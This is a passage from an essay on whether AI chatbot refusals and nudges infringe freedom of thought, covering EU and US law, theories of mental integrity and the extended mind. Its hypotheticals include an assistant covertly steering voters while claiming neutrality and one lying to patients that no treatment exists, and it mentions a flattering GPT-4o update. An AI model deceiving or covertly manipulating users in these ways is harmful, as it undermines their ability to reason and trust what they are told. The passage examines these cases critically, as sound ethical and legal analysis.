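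His approach is persuasive, but it gives little help to a user whose assistant refuses a request. The addressee in *Lamont* could demand that the government stop obstructing the mail, but not that a foreign government write to him. Similarly, a user's right to receive a chatbot's output protects against a government that orders refusals, but does not require the company to answer.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

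Unlike Article 18, the EU's AI Act binds companies directly. Its ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A practice violates the ban only if it meets every element of the ban.

| Element | Open refusal or helpline message | Hidden persuasion |
|---|---|---|
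| A company markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No | Probably, because it falsely claims to be neutral |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Unlikely | Probably, if the persuasion works |
| This causes people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Possibly | Possibly, but hard to prove |
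| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Unlikely | Uncertain |

The weapon refusal, the helpline message and the moral comment do not meet the second element, because the user can see what the assistant is doing. The one-sided refusal of the flyer conceals a double standard, but the user remains as able as before to decide whether to protest.

Even the hidden persuasion might escape the ban. If the bias were an accident of training, the company could deny that the technique was purposeful. A changed vote may also not count as significant harm, since the main examples in the Act's preamble are damage to health and to financial interests. The Act separately classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which means it regulates them rather than bans them. An authority could still argue that steering very large numbers of voters does significant harm to a group,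 but that argument would be untested.

A disguised refusal could meet every element of the ban. Suppose a developer did not want its assistant to discuss a certain treatment and designed it to tell patients that no treatment existed. This deliberate deception could seriously harm a patient who believed it and stopped looking. The ban would apply because of the lie, so an assistant that openly declined to discuss the treatment would not break it.

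A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not deception. An assistant that kept pressing its moral views on a seriously ill user might therefore break this rule even if it was open about those views.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of thought in Article 10 and a person's "physical and mental integrity" in Article 3. The Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they apply EU law, so it affects companies mainly through legislation. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights. According to Amnesty, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue that these assessments should cover both articles.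 This would apply to an AI assistant only if it were part of such a service or regulators classed it as one.

### When the state writes the rule

Governments sometimes decide which requests an AI assistant must refuse or what it must add to its answers. The company is then carrying out the state's decision, so the state cannot defend itself by arguing that human rights treaties do not bind private companies.

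China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. To comply, an assistant must refuse some political requests. These rules would be very hard to justify under Article 19 because they protect a government from its critics. They also come much closer to interfering with thought than a company's policy does. They apply to every lawful provider, so users cannot switch to another, and they are meant to promote an official set of values.

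Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people, also in effect requires AI systems to refuse certain requests. Its aim of protecting others is legitimate, and it has little to do with anyone's beliefs, but its breadth is disputed. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, and a July 2026 post on Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* page condemns such apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". In September a judge ruled against xAI in what appears to be the same case. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that the ruling was based on the company's waiting almost three months to sue, so it gives little guidance on when a state may order an AI system to refuse.

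The US government also sets conditions on the AI it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. That condition would rule out hidden persuasion. But the order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government is deciding which values count as bias.

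The order does not cover what companies sell to the public, though a company might prefer to train one model for both markets. American governments have wide freedom over what they buy, but less freedom to use money to control speech outside what they are paying for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal funds to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the funded work.

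Most of the new American chatbot laws aim to protect users from emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. Sixteen of those states had passed legislation by the end of July. Several states concentrated on children, partly because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws exempted child safety.

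California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires both refusals and nudges. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reminding adults as well as minors that the chatbot is not human.

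SB 243 would not require the helpline message in the grief case, because that user expressed no suicidal thoughts, but it could still make such messages more common. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while a needless crisis message carries no penalty, so a cautious company has a reason to send too many. Lawsuits like *Garcia* create the same incentive. The state's law is then part of the reason a user receives an unwanted message, even though the state did not order it.

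These requirements are still far from violating Article 18. The reminder is true and the user can ignore it, and a crisis number does not tell anyone what to believe about politics or religion. American courts also accept some compulsory commercial disclosures if they are purely factual and uncontroversial. A law requiring assistants to add the moral comment on assisted dying would be much harder to defend, because the state would be using a private conversation to promote its own answer to a contested moral question. If a state secretly ordered the hidden persuasion, Article 18 would apply to the state directly, and public safety would be no defence because the right is absolute.

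## Does a refusal violate mental integrity as philosophers define it?

The Covenant binds only states, but a moral right can also bind companies. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, holds that a person has a right against being treated in a certain way whenever others owe them a duty not to treat them that way. The duty need not be absolute, so a good enough reason can override it.

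Philosophers who defend a right to mental integrity model it on the right to bodily integrity, which helps explain why a doctor needs consent before giving an injection. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, notes that the European Court of Human Rights already derives a version of this right from the right to respect for private life, and that it can cover bullying at school and defamation in the media. The Court requires "sufficiently adverse" effects but has not explained what would be sufficient. Philosophers have concentrated instead on how an influence reaches the mind.

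### Direct and indirect interventions

In 2014 the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination. One of their examples is a restaurant that spikes its customers' drinks with a hormone that makes them hungrier, so they order more food. To separate such conduct from ordinary conversation, they distinguished two kinds of intervention. An indirect intervention is something a person sees, hears or otherwise senses, and then processes psychologically. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain some other way. They suggested that indirect interventions are generally permissible and direct ones are not.

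As Ligthart explains, the usual defence of this distinction is that people have more control over what they consciously perceive. They can question a remark before it shapes their beliefs, which they cannot do with an electric current applied to the brain.

By this standard none of the five cases violates mental integrity, because an assistant's words always reach the user through the senses. Even the hidden persuasion is not a violation, which is a reason to doubt the standard. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (Ratoff 2024) gives two more examples that count against it. Subliminal advertising also works through the senses, as does much of what happens in China's camps for Uyghurs, where the authorities make detainees sing songs declaring their love for the Communist Party in the hope that their attitudes will follow. Bublitz and Merkel acknowledged the difficulty, and the right they proposed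 also forbids exploiting a person's existing mental weaknesses.

Ienca and Andorno, who write on human rights and neuroscience, define a threat to mental integrity even more narrowly. It must act directly on neural signals, lack consent and cause harm, so no chatbot message could qualify. Ligthart rejects directness and harm as conditions of the right. He would instead consider them when deciding whether a significant interference is justified.

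### Why minds might need a right of their own

In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) use two cases to support a right that protects the mind separately from the body. In one, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and secretly slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the other, a barista thinks her customer looks wheezy and secretly gives him a mild asthma drug. The two drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree, but giving the antidepressant seems the more serious wrong, or at least a different one. A duty not to interfere with minds would explain the difference.

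Besides this appeal to intuition, Douglas and Forsberg name two other rationales for a legal right. One is consistency in justification, since the law already protects the body and similar reasons seem to apply to the mind. The other is technological development, for which they draw on Ienca and Andorno, who point out that advances in genetics led to new human rights, such as a right not to know one's own genetic information, and expect neuroscience to require new rights too. Douglas and Forsberg take no position on whether any of the three rationales succeeds, and write that they are "not at all convinced" that they do.

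Douglas and Forsberg suggest two limits on any right to mental integrity. An effect can be too slight to count, as when someone waves a hand near your arm and makes the hairs quiver. The means also matter. You would violate someone's bodily integrity if you made them retch by spiking their drink, but not if you did it by telling them a disgusting story. For the same reason, they doubt that a persuasive argument could violate mental integrity, even if it greatly changed the mind of someone who didn't want to hear it.

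### Attitudes formed in light of reasons

Ratoff proposes a principle that would explain this exception for argument: people have a right to form their attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, in light of reasons. Someone violates this right by causing a person to form or revise an attitude other than in light of reasons for it. In his example, someone uses a magnetic device to implant a desire to be vaccinated in a sleeping traveller. This violates the right even though the vaccine does the traveller good, because the device gives the traveller no reason to want it. Shouting arguments from a soapbox at passers-by who cannot help hearing them does not violate the right.

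His definition of a reason is broad enough that the smell of fresh bread is a reason to feel hungry and sad music is a reason to feel sad. He also requires reasons to be overt, meaning that they work through a person's awareness. He added this condition because of subliminal advertising. Without it, a brand name flashed too fast to notice might count as giving viewers a reason, since familiarity with a brand is some evidence that many people buy it and find it satisfactory.

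Douglas reached a similar account in stages. In his 2024 article he deliberately used a narrow definition, under which one person interferes with another's mind by altering a mental state through purely physical means. Nothing an assistant writes could do that. But he also imagined playing a sleeping man a buzzing sound that the man associates with good news, making his dream more cheerful. The sound works through a mental association, yet Douglas still found it plausible to call this interference.

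Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), accordingly extends the right to cover some actions that alter mental states through processes "insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration". *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), a summary from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, where Douglas works, specifies that the alteration must be significant. Besides drugs and brain stimulation, his examples include subliminal imagery and loot boxes, the random prizes in computer games that condition players to keep playing. This conditioning makes players want another box without teaching them anything that makes the game more worth playing.

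### Mastery of one's own mind

A rival view defines mental integrity by what people can do with their own minds, whatever methods others use on them. Ligthart quotes Lavazza's definition, "the individual's mastery of his mental states", and Hildt's similar right to control one's own brain states. This view should appeal to critics of refusals, because people can lose control of something by losing the means to control it. If someone wants to examine a belief that troubles them and their assistant won't discuss it, they have less control over that belief than they would if it had answered.

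Nobody has full mastery of their own mind. Ligthart cites Zohny and colleagues, who argue that thoughts, desires and beliefs mostly arise unbidden, and Bublitz and Merkel, who observe that people cannot change a belief just by wanting to. Zohny and colleagues therefore take mastery to mean freedom from other people's interference, but what counts as interference still has to be settled.

Douglas has a different objection, which is that someone can suffer the wrong without losing any control. Your housemate Lucien is gloomy and will not see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you attach electrodes to his head and lift his mood for a week. Most people would agree that you have wronged him. Douglas then changes the story to remove the possible explanations one by one:

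- A brain tumour caused the gloom, and Lucien could do nothing about it. You have taken no control from him.
- A barista caused the gloom by drugging his coffee. Somebody else was already determining his mood, so you have not made him any less independent.
- The barista's drug makes Lucien gloomy only in dreams that he never remembers. You have not disturbed his reasoning or anything he does while awake.

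Douglas thinks you wrong Lucien in every version. Touching his head without permission is only part of the wrong. If the current had changed his brain but not his mental life, the act would seem less intrusive. Douglas concludes that a right against interference with the mind itself best explains the difference.

The argument rests on intuitions about strange cases, so a reader who sees little wrong with brightening a forgotten dream can resist it. If it succeeds, the complaint about refusals is harder to sustain, because in every version somebody else alters Lucien's mind, whereas a refusal at most leaves users with less help in changing their own. Defining the right by mastery would also make it very broad. If people had a right to anything that would increase their control over their thoughts, a teacher who ended a lesson on time would violate it. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) warn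 in *Neurorights in question* that some definitions of mental integrity are so broad that violations are everywhere, which trivialises the serious ones.

### The five cases, step by step

Douglas's account can serve as a test with three steps:

1. Does the assistant significantly alter one of the user's mental states?
2. If it does, is the process insensitive to the reasons for and against the change?
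3. Did the user consent?

A violation requires the answer to be yes to the first two questions and no to the third. Even then, a violation is likely but not certain, because Douglas says that the right covers "some" such actions.

The first step depends partly on which mental state changes. In "Protecting Minds" (2026), a blog post about a single page of his book, Thomas Douglas suggests that a mental state can be important because many others depend on it, or because the person identifies with it or values it highly, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago.

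| Case | Significant change? | Process | Consent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon refusal | No | The user reads an open statement | Not needed | No violation |
| One-sided flyer refusal | No | The user reads an open statement, without learning of the double standard | Not needed | No violation |
| Helpline message | Probably not | Mostly understanding, with perhaps some association | No | No violation |
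| Moral comment | Possibly | The user weighs an open opinion | No | No violation |
| Hidden persuasion | Yes, if it works | Reasoning from slanted material that the user believes is neutral | Only to a neutral comparison | Probable violation |

Neither refusal meets the first condition for violating mental integrity. The user learns that the assistant will not help, and may be annoyed, but that belief is true and based on good evidence. The person who wanted the flyer still thinks the same of both governments. The double standard is unfair, but treating a user unfairly is a different wrong from interfering with their mind.

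The helpline message needs more care, because grief for a parent is important in the same way as Douglas's attachment to his friend. Substantially altering that grief without engaging the user's reason would be serious. The message could darken the user's mood through association, much as the buzzing sound brightened the sleeper's dream, but a momentary change in mood is too slight to count. Douglas is unsure whether to include indirect effects, such as a new passion for model trains in someone whose gloom you had secretly treated. Whether they count would matter if the message led the user to stop writing about the parent altogether.

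The moral comment resembles Douglas's example of someone who tells off a stranger for dropping litter, which changes the stranger's mental state without permission but does not wrong the stranger. A disapproving tone is harder to classify, and Douglas leaves open whether a frown or a pointed question can communicate a reason. A comment that explained why the assistant thought assisted dying right or wrong would give the user something to assess. One that only made the user feel ashamed would be closer to interference, though a single remark probably would not violate the right.

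The hidden persuasion is difficult to judge at the second step because the user does reason. Every point in the comparison may be true, and a voter who moves towards a candidate after reading them is responding to them as reasons. If the process begins when the voter starts reading, it looks sensitive to reasons, except where order and emphasis have their own effect. But it looks insensitive if it begins when the assistant chooses the points, because the assistant would have left out any strong argument for the other candidate, and the voter would have moved the same way however good that argument was.

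Lawyers and newspaper columnists select their facts, as the assistant does, but openly one-sided speech probably doesn't violate the right. People know that a lawyer is arguing for a client, so they discount what they hear, and their conclusions stay responsive to reasons the lawyer left out. Hidden persuasion by an assistant that falsely claims to be neutral probably does violate the right, because users don't know to allow for its bias.

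On Douglas's account, a company could not defend itself by saying that the user was free to consult another assistant. Douglas considers a version of the case in which Lucien knew about the electrodes in advance and could have locked his bedroom door but did not, and finds the treatment just as wrong. The company also could not defend itself by saying that such persuasion often fails, because Douglas thinks that an unreliable stimulation procedure would wrong Lucien no less on the nights when it worked.

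Consent might be a better test. Ratoff suggests that people who buy a fashion magazine implicitly accept the influence of its advertisements. By the same reasoning, people who chose an assistant that advertised its political outlook might accept its political influence. The voter in this case asked for neutrality, and so did not accept such influence.

### Where Ratoff's test gives a different answer

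Douglas's and Ratoff's accounts usually agree, but Ratoff's is more lenient towards the hidden persuasion. He imagines a friend who says over the phone that they have dyed their hair black. The listener believes it because the friend said so, and Ratoff counts this testimony as an overt reason "irrespective of whether I am actually telling the truth". If a lie can be an overt reason, so can a selective list of facts and a false assurance that the list is balanced. On Ratoff's account, an assistant that changed a vote by these means alone would leave the voter's mental autonomy intact.

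That is hard to accept as a full description of what happened to the voter. Ratoff could reply that lying is wrong in its own right, and that a right to mental autonomy need not explain every wrong involving a mind. Douglas likewise distinguishes manipulation from interference. In his 2024 article, he said it is unclear whether deception and framing effects should be called "interference".

Ratoff may be stricter about the order in which an assistant presents its points. He says that a candidate's place at the top of a ballot is, on the face of it, no reason to vote for that candidate, so using the order to win votes would violate the right. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that most nudges do give reasons. A default option, for example, works as an implied recommendation. If putting a point first also works as a recommendation, the process by which it influences the user might count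 as sensitive to reasons and pass Douglas's test. It could still fail Ratoff's requirement that reasons be overt, since few readers notice how the order affects them. Ratoff leaves open whether nudges really bypass awareness in this way.

Ratoff's formal test also has no threshold of significance, though he grants that some influences may be too trivial to matter. Even so, the test doesn't condemn the helpline message for slightly affecting a reader's mood, because Ratoff takes a broad view of what counts as a reason. If sad music gives a listener reason to feel sad, a message about suicide presumably gives a grieving reader reason to feel uneasy.

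Douglas and Ratoff also differ over refusals. Douglas describes a right against interference, while Ratoff thinks the right to mental autonomy has a positive side too. He compares it to the right to life, which forbade anyone to shoot President Kennedy and also obliged people nearby to get him medical attention after he was shot. Similarly, "appropriately situated others", such as teachers and mental health professionals, may have a duty to help people make up their own minds, which they could breach by refusing.

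A general-purpose assistant is not obviously in a teacher's position. But suppose a school gave its pupils an AI tutor for a modern history course, and the tutor refused to discuss one of the governments on the syllabus. The pupils could reasonably complain that the school, or the company it hired, had failed to help them form their own views. The duty would not cover the request for a nerve agent recipe, because a recipe doesn't help anyone decide what to think. It would hardly cover the flyer either, since that user had already decided.

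### When nothing bypasses reason

The strongest objection to all these tests is that people can reason well and still form bad beliefs because somebody kept the evidence from them. Suppose a user has read that a common vaccine causes infertility and asks an assistant what the studies found. The assistant declines to discuss it, and the user goes on believing the rumour. On Douglas's account this is not a violation, because the refusal neither bypassed the user's reason nor changed a belief. Yet the belief is less well founded than it would have been after an honest answer. Similarly, a censor who removed every book on one side of a question could leave a whole country reasoning carefully to the wrong conclusion.

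Ratoff's test does not cover this user because it applies only when someone causes a person to form or revise an attitude, although his phrase "the right to form attitudes in light of reasons" seems broad enough to include the user. Ratoff could appeal to the positive side of the right, but only if the assistant were in a position to owe the user help.

The objection succeeds against anyone who holds that thinking well requires only sensitivity to reasons. People also need access to reasons, and a test that examines only what happens to the reasons they already have will miss a lack of others. But depriving people of reasons does not necessarily violate their mental integrity. The user has lost information, which is the kind of loss that Article 19 of the Covenant deals with, and a critic can call the refusal harmful and badly judged without claiming that it interfered with anyone's mind.

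It matters how openly the assistant refuses. A user who reads "I don't discuss vaccine safety" knows that something is missing and can allow for the gap or look elsewhere. A user who reads only "I can't help with that" has to guess the reason. They might conclude that the evidence is too alarming to share, which would strengthen the rumour that vaccines are unsafe. That would be the user's own inference, but the company could have prevented it by having the assistant say that it doesn't discuss the topic.

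### Three librarians and the choice of baseline

Whether the vaccine refusal made this user worse off depends on the comparison. They lost only a few seconds compared with not asking, but a great deal compared with getting an answer. The second baseline is too demanding, because it implies that everyone who could have informed the user and didn't has harmed them. A more plausible baseline is what the user was entitled to expect, given the assistant's role and what the company had promised. This explains why the school's tutor can wrong a pupil by saying nothing, while a stranger on a train cannot.

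We can use these baselines to judge whether a refusal harms someone or breaks a duty. Douglas's cases suggest that interference depends instead on whether someone altered a person's mind and how they did it. In the case where the barista drugged Lucien's coffee, the electrodes leave him better off than he would have been without them, but using them still wrongs him. So a company cannot excuse interference by pointing to a good result, and critics need more than a bad result to show that interference occurred.

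A company might also say that a refusal is an omission, and critics might reply that the company deliberately trained the model to refuse. Both are right. Training is an act, but the company performs it on its own product, and the user still simply doesn't get help. The example of three librarians shows when an omission becomes something worse.

The first librarian declines to fetch a book. The reader knows exactly what has happened and can still search the shelves or go to another library. The weapon refusal is like this, and so is each refusal of the flyer, though a librarian who fetched books criticizing one government but never another would be failing at the job. An employee who may use only Copilot is more like a reader in a library where only staff can reach the shelves. Declining still does not alter that reader's mind, but it is much easier to argue that the librarian owes the reader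 help.

Another librarian hides the book and says that the library has never owned a copy. The reader believes this and stops looking. An assistant resembles this librarian if it falsely says that no reliable information exists or that it lacks an ability. The lie to patients that could breach the EU's ban is the same act with graver consequences. A silent switch to a stricter model is somewhat similar, because users may take a cautious answer for the best that their chosen model can give. By Ratoff's test, the librarian's lie leaves the right to mental integrity intact, because the reader has formed a belief in light of testimony. Douglas would put the lie in his grey area. In either case, the reader has a strong complaint of deception that does not depend on a theory of mental integrity.

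The last librarian tears out the pages that favour one side and hands over the rest as if it were complete. The reader's opinions do change, and no argument on the missing pages can affect them, however strong it is. The reader doesn't know that anything is missing, so can't allow for it. The hidden persuasion works in the same way, and so does the reply in OpenAI's example that gives only the reasons for adopting a dog, though on a much smaller matter.

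Every answer leaves something out. An omission is like a page torn from a book only if the missing information bears on the question and the reader has been led to think that nothing important is missing. A partial answer about methamphetamine that openly withholds the quantities and temperatures doesn't meet the second condition, because the reader knows they have been left out.

Some philosophers believe that a diary can be part of a person's mind. If they are right, and the pages came from the reader's own diary, Douglas would be prepared to say that the librarian had interfered with the reader's mind.

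## If people think with chatbots, does a refusal interrupt their thinking?

The extended mind thesis holds that a diary can be part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers defend it in *The Extended Mind* (1998) with an example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too.

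Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They argue that it doesn't matter that the notebook is outside his head.

Clark and Chalmers write that when a person works closely with an external aid, taking the aid away lowers their competence just as removing part of the brain would. If an assistant can be part of a user's mind in this way, critics of refusals have a much stronger argument, because a refusal would interfere with the user's own thinking as well as withhold outside help.

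### Does an assistant meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. They consider the last one, that Otto accepted the information in the past, open to argument. An assistant with memory produces two things to compare with the notebook: the notes it keeps about a user and the answers it writes to new requests.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Notes the assistant keeps | Answer to a new request |
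|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | For a few heavy users | For a few heavy users |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Usually | Only if the assistant answers |
| He trusts it automatically | Yes | Often | Sometimes, but unwisely |
| He consciously accepted the information in the past | Yes | Yes, if the user supplied or checked it | No, because the answer did not exist |

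The notes do fairly well. One doubt is that an assistant's software may choose which notes to retrieve, whereas Otto decides when to open his notebook. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) met a similar problem with a chatbot they had built, which drew on passages from Clark's publications. They doubted that the passages were part of the chatbot's extended mind, because a separate app fetched them. But they thought a helper who fetched information for Otto might be part of his extended mind if the helper was responding to his requests or anticipating his needs. An assistant that looks up a user's notes to answer the user's question is quite like that helper.

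A chatbot's new answers have a weaker claim to being part of the user's mind. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Some people now fit that description, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people should not automatically accept what a language model tells them, and concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". The users who come closest to meeting the conditions are therefore those who trust their assistant more than they should.

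Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street because the address is already in his notebook. Someone who asks an assistant a new question has no such entry until it answers, so a refusal cannot take a belief away.

Other philosophers have proposed stricter conditions to avoid what critics call "cognitive bloat", which means counting almost everything a person uses as part of their mind. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, require the person and the device to keep affecting each other through feedback loops. Phone numbers on a SIM card don't qualify, because the owner only reads them. Pen and paper can qualify when someone is working through a hard calculation, since each line they write affects what they do next. A long conversation with an assistant fits this standard much better than a list of stored facts does, because every reply shapes the next message, so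 the best case against refusals is about conversations of this kind.

### Thinking aloud

People often work out what they think by doing something outside their heads. Tetris players can rotate a falling block on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but need about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate it mentally. Clark and Chalmers cite research showing that players often rotate a block to find out whether it will fit, as well as to put it in place. They also mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes.

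Shaheed quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's remark that in many cases "our thoughts become choate [fully formed] only through their expression". On this view, he writes, restricting expression may stifle the development of thought.

The user in the helpline case, writing about a dead parent, may not know what they feel until they have written it down and read a reply. They can keep thinking it through if the assistant gives the crisis number and then responds to what they wrote. But critics are right that an assistant that gives the number and refuses to discuss the parent any further has interrupted the user's thinking, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

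An interruption does not necessarily violate freedom of thought, though. The user has already put the thought into words, loses only the next reply, and can go on writing in the same window, in a notebook or to another assistant. Shaheed also warns that giving expressions of thought the same absolute protection as thought itself may stretch the right too far.

Thinking aloud has little to do with the weapon refusal. It is somewhat relevant to the flyer, because people can discover while drafting an argument that they no longer believe it. But this user can still draft the flyer, and may well learn more from that than from reading a finished one.

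### What would follow for people's rights

Carter and Palermos define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties. They conclude that if a device can be such a part, as the extended mind thesis implies, then deliberately damaging it can be assault.

Carter and Palermos imagine a hacker whose malware ruins two laptops, one brand new and one whose owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. The hacker has damaged the first owner's property but, they argue, has assaulted the second owner. They also cite Neil Harbisson, an artist born unable to see colour, who has a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012 police tried to pull it off his head. If the police had damaged it so that he heard the wrong colours, Carter and Palermos think it would be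 mere prejudice in favour of biology to call that property damage. They present the idea as worth serious consideration but don't urge anyone to adopt it.

*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to mental integrity, again without endorsing the extended mind thesis. Suppose someone rips the museum's address out of Otto's notebook just after he says he wants to go there. If the notebook is part of his mind, this could infringe his right to mental integrity as much as tampering with the brain circuits that store Inga's memories would infringe hers. The interference at issue is intentionally altering a person's mental states by altering whatever physically holds them, as tearing out the page does. Declining to write a new page for Otto is not this kind of interference, because it leaves his notebook unchanged.

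Critics might do better to appeal to a different right, which Dore-Horgan and Douglas argue for in *Thinking What We Want*: the moral right to acquire control of one's own thoughts. One of their examples is a man who has given up smoking but thinks about cigarettes whenever he smells smoke. He has a powerful interest in controlling these thoughts, and they are his own business, just like his body. Other people should therefore not obstruct him if he tries to learn a psychological technique for suppressing them.

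If he asks an assistant to take him through such a technique and it declines, the refusal may be unhelpful, but Dore-Horgan and Douglas defend only a right against obstruction and leave open whether anyone has to provide the means. A government that ordered every assistant to refuse him, however, would be obstructing him.

The right also has limits. Another of their characters, Jon, wants to train his brain to resist evidence of global warming. They think he has no right to this kind of control, because people who depend on each other for knowledge have a duty to form their beliefs responsibly. Even if companies did have to provide some help, an assistant could refuse Jon's request.

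### Declining, deleting and withdrawing

Complaints about assistants interrupting thought can conflate three different events. An assistant may decline a new request, a company may delete memories a user has stored, or it may withdraw or replace the model a user relies on.

Deleting an assistant's memories of a user comes closest to interference. Imagine a user with dementia who has told an assistant her neighbours' names, where she keeps her keys and which relatives she no longer speaks to, and who consults it as Otto consults his notebook. If the company wiped these notes without warning, it would be doing the equivalent of tearing pages out of Otto's notebook. Secretly editing them would be worse. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who believes the museum is on 51st Street because his notebook says so. Anyone who changed the entry would change his belief without giving him a reason.

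Carter and Palermos argue that if people can replace a broken device by restoring a copy from the cloud, then the copy is what needs protecting, and companies that hold such copies may owe users more than the law has so far recognised. But a user who never wrote, read or relied on OpenAI's safety summaries would lose no part of their mind if the company deleted them.

The best-known withdrawal is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but restored it within days after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A petition to bring it back had almost 21,000 signatures when TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* covered the protest. Quiroz-Gutierrez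 (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun building their own versions.

According to *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model from ChatGPT consumer app*, users could still open their old conversations, but a newer model, GPT-5.2, answered any new messages in them instead of GPT-4o.

The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called GPT-4o's retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset", which comes close to the extended mind argument. Posts with the hashtag more often described a different loss. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 of these posts from between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% appealed to trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, while 11% appealed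 to personal help with work, study, creative projects or decisions, or to a history of working together.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for their work. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Both samples consist of people who joined a protest, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about users in general. But they suggest that many of the people who minded most felt they had lost a companion, which can be a terrible loss without being damage to one's own mind.

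The argument about the two laptops fits the minority better. A person who had built a creative business around GPT-4o, and had spent many months learning how to get good work from it, was much like the second owner. But the hacker meant to do damage, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to impair anyone's thinking. It expected the retirement to frustrate some users, but its stated aim was to concentrate on the models most people use. The stronger complaint is about how OpenAI withdrew the model, with no warning for many users in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in 2026. Lai suggests that companies could offer archives or continued access to old models.

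Silently replacing the model a person is using is closer to interference than openly withdrawing it. When OpenAI's router passes a sensitive message to another model, a user who doesn't notice will trust the new model because of their experience with the old one. It is as if someone had started writing in Otto's notebook in his handwriting. Whether this harms the user's thinking depends on the new model's answers, but the user has lost the chance to decide whether to trust them.

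An open refusal of a new request is less like interference than any of these other events, because it removes nothing the user has stored and the user knows it happened.

### Could the law protect an assistant as part of the mind?

The right to freedom of thought is absolute, so treating devices as part of thought would have drastic results. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But if the law fully protected a phone's contents as thought, even a warrant would not be enough, and police could never search a kidnapper's phone for the victim's location. Shaheed raises this problem for the justice system and notes that the right to privacy already gives diaries and phones qualified protection.

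Absolute protection would also stop companies from fixing their products. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Any user who had come to think with the flattering version could have claimed a right to keep it. Because one model serves many people, a company can't keep it unchanged for one user while correcting it for the rest. A moral right that good reasons can override, such as the right to mental integrity, avoids these results.

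Another objection is that an assistant, unlike a notebook, has dispositions of its own. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) uses the term "midtention" for the hybrid agency that can result when a person and a language model work very closely together. If the agency is hybrid, some of it does not belong to the user.

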